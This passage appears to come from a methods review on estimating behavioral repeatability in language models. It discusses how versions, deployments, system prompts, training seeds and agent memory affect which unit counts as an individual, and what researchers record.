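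Agreement in both rank and level would still be weak evidence of a shared individual, since two actors given the same character notes will also perform similarly. Stronger evidence would be lasting peculiarities that the persona's description did not imply and that reappeared on the second model. GPT-5-mini's personas seem to have few such peculiarities. The attributes left 0.147 human units of its variance unpredicted, of which variation between repeated calls accounted for 0.098. The remaining 0.049 is about 8% of the total variance, and some of it may come from combinations of attributes that the regression missed.

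A researcher can identify a prompted persona on different models by its description, so R for personas across weights measures how consistently a description produces the same behavior from model to model. A persona created by fine-tuning cannot be identified this way because it exists as a change to one model's weights. To look for it in a second model, a researcher would have to repeat the training there and test whether the two fine-tuned models behave alike on tasks outside the training data.

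## Checkpoints and deployments as individuals

To retest a fine-tuned persona, researchers have to find the checkpoint that contains it, which is often hard with commercial models. Developers replace the checkpoint behind a product name several times a year, and the same checkpoint can behave differently in a chat app than through an API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a model.

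### One product over time or several relatives

Suppose a researcher scores several chatbots for bluntness, testing two successive versions of each, and finds that the variance is 0.20 among chatbots, 0.10 among versions of one chatbot and 0.20 among runs of one version.

| Individual | Among-individual variance | Within-individual variance | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.20 | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.40 |
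| Version | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Version, within one product | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

If the product is the individual, a new version is a change within that individual, like a finch growing from subadult to adult, and the 0.10 counts as within-individual variance. If the versions are separate but related individuals, the 0.10 counts as between-individual variance and goes in the numerator of repeatability.

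A study with only one version of each product can't separate the 0.10 from the 0.20. Its R of 0.60 describes how well one run predicts another run of the same version. Using it to predict how the next version will behave would lead to overconfidence, because R for the product is 0.40.

A finch keeps its body as it ages, but a new version of a product may be anything from the old weights with a little more training to a new model built from scratch. It is therefore safer to treat each version as the individual by default and include the product as a higher level in the mixed model. The product is the right unit for claims about what its customers will experience over the years.

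Behavior can change a lot between versions. In *DelusionEval* (2026), the rate of delusion-linked behavior was 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo, about 50% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Because the rate rose before it fell, a linear correction for release date would leave much of the variance among versions. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) follows 240 people who took health questions to both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and 19.0% of their conversations with GPT-5 were flagged as unsafe, compared with 27.8% with GPT-5.1. Differences between users can't explain the rise because the same people used both versions, but the GPT-5.1 conversations took place later, so part of the rise may come from changes in what people asked.

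### Changes under an unchanged name

A version name doesn't guarantee that researchers are testing the same thing each time. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. Two runs of one configuration on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, while different configurations usually differed by 0.67 to 0.88.

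Three of the services changed during the month. When Mistral moved the account to a new interface, its chatbot's comments on the actions lengthened from 31 to 90 characters on average, and its confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale. Vasilyev recommends treating the Mistral data as coming from two systems. Treating the chatbot as one individual adds the shift to V_W. On six days Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cutoff than usual and wrote longer comments, which suggests that a different model or configuration was running under the same name. Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days in the week before the release of Opus 5.5, then returned to normal. Vasilyev found no announced cause for this change.

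Researchers who use an API can request a fixed model version. Anthropic states that it doesn't change the weights behind a model identifier, although the software that serves them may change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August under one identifier, with reasoning turned off. The effect of answer-option order roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while a bias related to question wording stayed at −0.273, so a single summary score could have hidden the change.

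*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more extreme case with a date-stamped version of GPT-4o. A measure of the model's influence on other agents' preferences averaged 1.18 in eight runs in May and exactly zero in eight runs in June. The paper attributes the change to a silent update, but eight exact zeros could also come from a technical fault, like the stored responses that Anand caught.

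Such changes are common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 API endpoints (addresses that each serve one model) from ten providers over more than four months. The researchers requested a single token each time and watched for shifts in the probabilities the model assigned. They conclude that undisclosed changes are pervasive, even for open models. Anyone can download an open model's weights, but each host chooses how to run the model.

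To tell a real change from chance, researchers need to know how much two samples from an unchanged model differ. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this comparison a null test and points out that most studies of drift omit it.

### Retraining as a source of individuals

Researchers can draw models at random from a population by training the same model repeatedly and changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. The population is all the models that the same training procedure could have produced. Released versions are not random draws from any population.

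*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new runs of pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. With five existing runs, this gives ten runs with different random seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The number of individuals at any one size is therefore ten, not fifty. On two science tests, runs of the same size scored about equally well overall but differed much more in which questions they answered correctly. Agreement between their individual answers, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was only about 0.5. Part of this disagreement is probably due to small models guessing at many questions.

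Two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, were outliers whose training had briefly gone wrong. With ten seeds, an estimate of V_A can depend heavily on whether it includes such a run. Measures of gender bias also varied widely between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias. Scoring every run on two separate halves of the test items would help to distinguish these explanations, because a lasting difference between runs should appear in both.

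Repeating only the fine-tuning is cheaper, and several studies have found that the seed matters for behavior:

- *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares sets of five models fine-tuned on the same data. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.
- *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) covers six training runs of a speech model. For Black speakers, the spread among runs was 2.7 times as wide as the interval that a single run would have reported.
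- *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports typical standard deviations of 0.012 to 0.076 over three seeds in a score for agreement with Democratic positions. The size depended on the model and the training method.

Seed variance gives a baseline for comparing models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats the spread among retrained copies as the result of "doing nothing at all". If two models differ no more than two seeds of one recipe do, the difference may not come from anything their developers did deliberately. Testing a model on more questions can't reveal this variance. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out, resampling the questions shows how a result might change with different questions, but not with another training run.

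A repeatability estimated from seeds describes one training recipe. It leaves out differences between developers in data, design and later training, which may account for most of the variance among frontier models. The PolyPythias are also far smaller than any frontier model, and nobody outside a frontier developer can repeat its training runs.

The population could also be models fine-tuned on different data, but V_A then depends largely on which data the researcher chooses, as with a list of characters. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share of harmful advice from none to all. When the model reasoned before answering, its behavior was indistinguishable from that of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share exceeded three quarters. With reasoning turned off, the same weights gave worse answers as the harmful share grew. Across the variants up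 to three quarters, V_A would therefore be near zero with reasoning on and clearly above zero with it off.

### The same weights in different surroundings

Reasoning is one of many settings that can differ between deployments of the same weights. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations in which a simulated user described delusions or conspiracy theories to ChatGPT-4o or ChatGPT-5. They tested each model on the chat website and through the API version OpenAI provides for evaluating the website's model. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as on the website, and it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often on the website. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction.

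The difference between the two models therefore depended on where the team tested them, an interaction between weights and deployment. Each combination had only 14 conversations, and the team had to rely on OpenAI's statements that the underlying models matched. The API version of ChatGPT-5 also changed. In August it showed about ten times as much negative as positive behavior, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed.

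Software between the researcher and the model can add text to the prompt. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* describes a command-line program for Claude that, by default, sends each question with descriptions of 30 tools and a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering. A researcher who used it to ask moral questions would be testing a coding-assistant deployment of Claude.

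Numerical precision seems to matter less. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compares nine ways of running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Varying only the number of requests processed together changed the most probable next token for 1.0% of prompts, mainly where two tokens were nearly tied. BF16, a number format with fewer significant digits than FP16, moved the model's output about eight times as far from a high-precision reference. These effects were small on average, but outside researchers can't always find out which format they are getting. The French government's platform for comparing models, described in *compar:IA* (2026), relies on hosts that may serve lower-precision versions without disclosing it.

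### Pseudo-repeatability and the swap test

Lasting differences between deployments can be mistaken for differences between models. Biologists call the equivalent problem in animals pseudo-repeatability. It would occur on Wilson's food patches if researchers tested each animal only on its own patch. Niemelä and Dingemanse (2017), in *Individual versus pseudo-repeatability in behaviour*, studied the problem in wild field crickets by measuring how close a threat could come before a cricket fled. Some adults moved between burrows naturally, while the researchers moved others to new burrows and kept a third group from moving.

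| Adult crickets | Variance due to individual | Variance due to burrow |
|---|---|---|
| Moved naturally | 17.2% | 10.3% |
| Moved by the researchers | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| Kept at one burrow | 31.1% (both combined) | Not separable |

Keeping the crickets at one burrow raised their apparent repeatability to 31.1%, close to the sum of the individual and burrow shares in the other groups. Handling the crickets caused no detectable bias. Juveniles don't change burrows on their own, so only moving them could separate the individual's effect from the burrow's. Moving them gave shares of 10.0% for the individual and 6.0% for the burrow.

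A model's behavior in its developer's app can be a misleading guide to the model itself, which is a problem when people can use the model only through that app. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that Grok 4's website gave scores between 10 and 92 when researchers repeatedly asked it to assess a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. Two weeks later, after an undocumented change, the scores were all between 70 and 75. The average score through the API was 24.8 both times. Someone who tested only the website in the second period would have found very consistent scores and might have attributed that consistency to the model's weights.

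Swapping system prompts between models is the equivalent of moving crickets. The researcher runs every model under every developer's prompt, with several conversations for each combination. Suppose the variance in bluntness is 0.10 for weights, 0.15 for prompts, 0.05 for their interaction and 0.20 for runs. If every model keeps its own prompt, the researcher cannot separate the first three, and R is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. After the swap, R for weights across prompts is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20. Real figures could be less simple, because a developer may write a prompt to counteract a habit of its model. The two effects would then partly cancel until the researcher separated them.

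Anyone can do this with open models, and with closed models whose APIs accept a system prompt. Anthropic publishes the real prompts for its chat app. A fuller test would also run the same weights on several hosts, at several precisions, and with and without tools. The variance among these deployments shows how much behavior depends on how the model is deployed.

The same design can separate the effects of different stages of training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on their own instruction data and on each other's, with three seeds per combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data, and the result was the same with Llama2-7B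 and Mistral-7B. This supports treating models with a shared base as relatives, but each comparison involved only two bases, too few to estimate how much bases differ in general.

### Copies with separate memories

Memory is harder to classify than a system prompt, because an agent can build it through its own activity and carry it into the next test. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) tested whether interaction changes copies of one model. Each run had eight agents with the same weights (Qwen3-122B-FP8), system prompt and sampling settings. Half received one private briefing about how to divide a budget, and half received another. In the main condition, the agents then talked in pairs for 30 rounds, within two separate groups of four.

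Before and after, each agent answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. An agent's drift is the sum of the absolute changes in its five trait scores.

| Condition | Runs per scenario | Mean drift, community grant | Mean drift, workforce budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing only | 5 | 0.762 | 0.713 |
| Briefing and private reasoning | 5 | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| Briefing and conversation | 8 | 1.680 | 1.625 |

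Conversation raised drift by about 0.92 in the first scenario and 0.91 in the second (p = 0.0008 and 0.0039), or roughly 0.18 points per trait. But about three quarters of this increase also occurred when agents reasoned alone for the same number of rounds, and the remaining difference was not significant in either scenario. The experiment is good evidence that accumulated text changes a copy's answers, but weak evidence that contact with other agents has an additional effect.

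The claim in the title, that interaction makes the copies dependent, has less support. Zheng and colleagues grouped agents by run and calculated ICCs for drift of −0.079 and 0.034 with conversation, and 0.129 and 0.043 without it, so agents that had talked were no more alike in their drift than agents that had not. The paper's highest design effect, 1.91, comes from a condition with no interaction. These ICCs are imprecise because each is based on only five or eight runs. Counting each group discussion as one replicate is still wise, because its members can influence each other.

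None of these ICCs measures an agent's repeatability, which would require measuring each agent several times after the discussion. Drift can also occur without making copies differ from one another. In the grant scenario, extraversion and neuroticism rose in all eight conversation runs, relative to the agents that had only the briefing.

Shared experiences may do little to differentiate agents, even ones that start out different. In *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026), 100 personas went through the same life events. The standard deviation of their trait scores was about 0.7 at the start, but the standard deviation of the changes after an event was typically only 0.19. Copies therefore probably need different histories to become distinct.

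For a repeatability estimate, copies become separate individuals when each has its own stored memory, that memory is loaded at every test, and the differences between copies reappear from test to test. To check this, a researcher can save each copy's memory after the copies have had separate histories, start several new conversations from each saved state without letting the tests alter it, and group the scores by copy. As with a branched conversation, this doesn't show whether the differences last. To learn that, the researcher has to give the copies more unrelated work and test them again, which Zheng and colleagues did not do.

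In such a study, the individual is the combination of weights and memory. Loading one copy's memory into another copy with the same weights moves the individual to that copy, and deleting the memory ends the individual.

### What to record

Incomplete records can make a unit impossible to find again. In one of the additional comparisons by Zheng and colleagues, the runs with conversation used a DeepSeek model under the name "deepseek-chat", while the runs without it used "deepseek-v4-flash". Nobody recorded the exact revisions, so a difference between the two conditions could be due to the model instead of the conversation.

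| Detail | What to record |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact model identifier; for open weights, a checksum of the file; for retrained models, the seed and training step |
| Date | The date and time of every run |
| Provider | The company and the route (website, app, API or intermediary), plus the serving software and precision if known |
| System prompt | The full text, including anything added by client software, or a note that it is hidden |
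| Settings | Temperature, reasoning level, available tools and any sampling seed |
| Memory | Whether it was on, a saved copy of its contents, and whether the test could change it |

These details can't reveal a change that the provider doesn't disclose. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* therefore recommends repeating some of the original prompts before combining data from different dates, and reporting how far the answers moved. In that study, Claude models gave matching answers 97.5% to 98.8% of the time when prompts were repeated two to four weeks apart, which gives a rough standard for no drift. Researchers should also alternate between models throughout a study. If they test one model in May and another in June, a change in a service both models depend on will look like a difference between the models.
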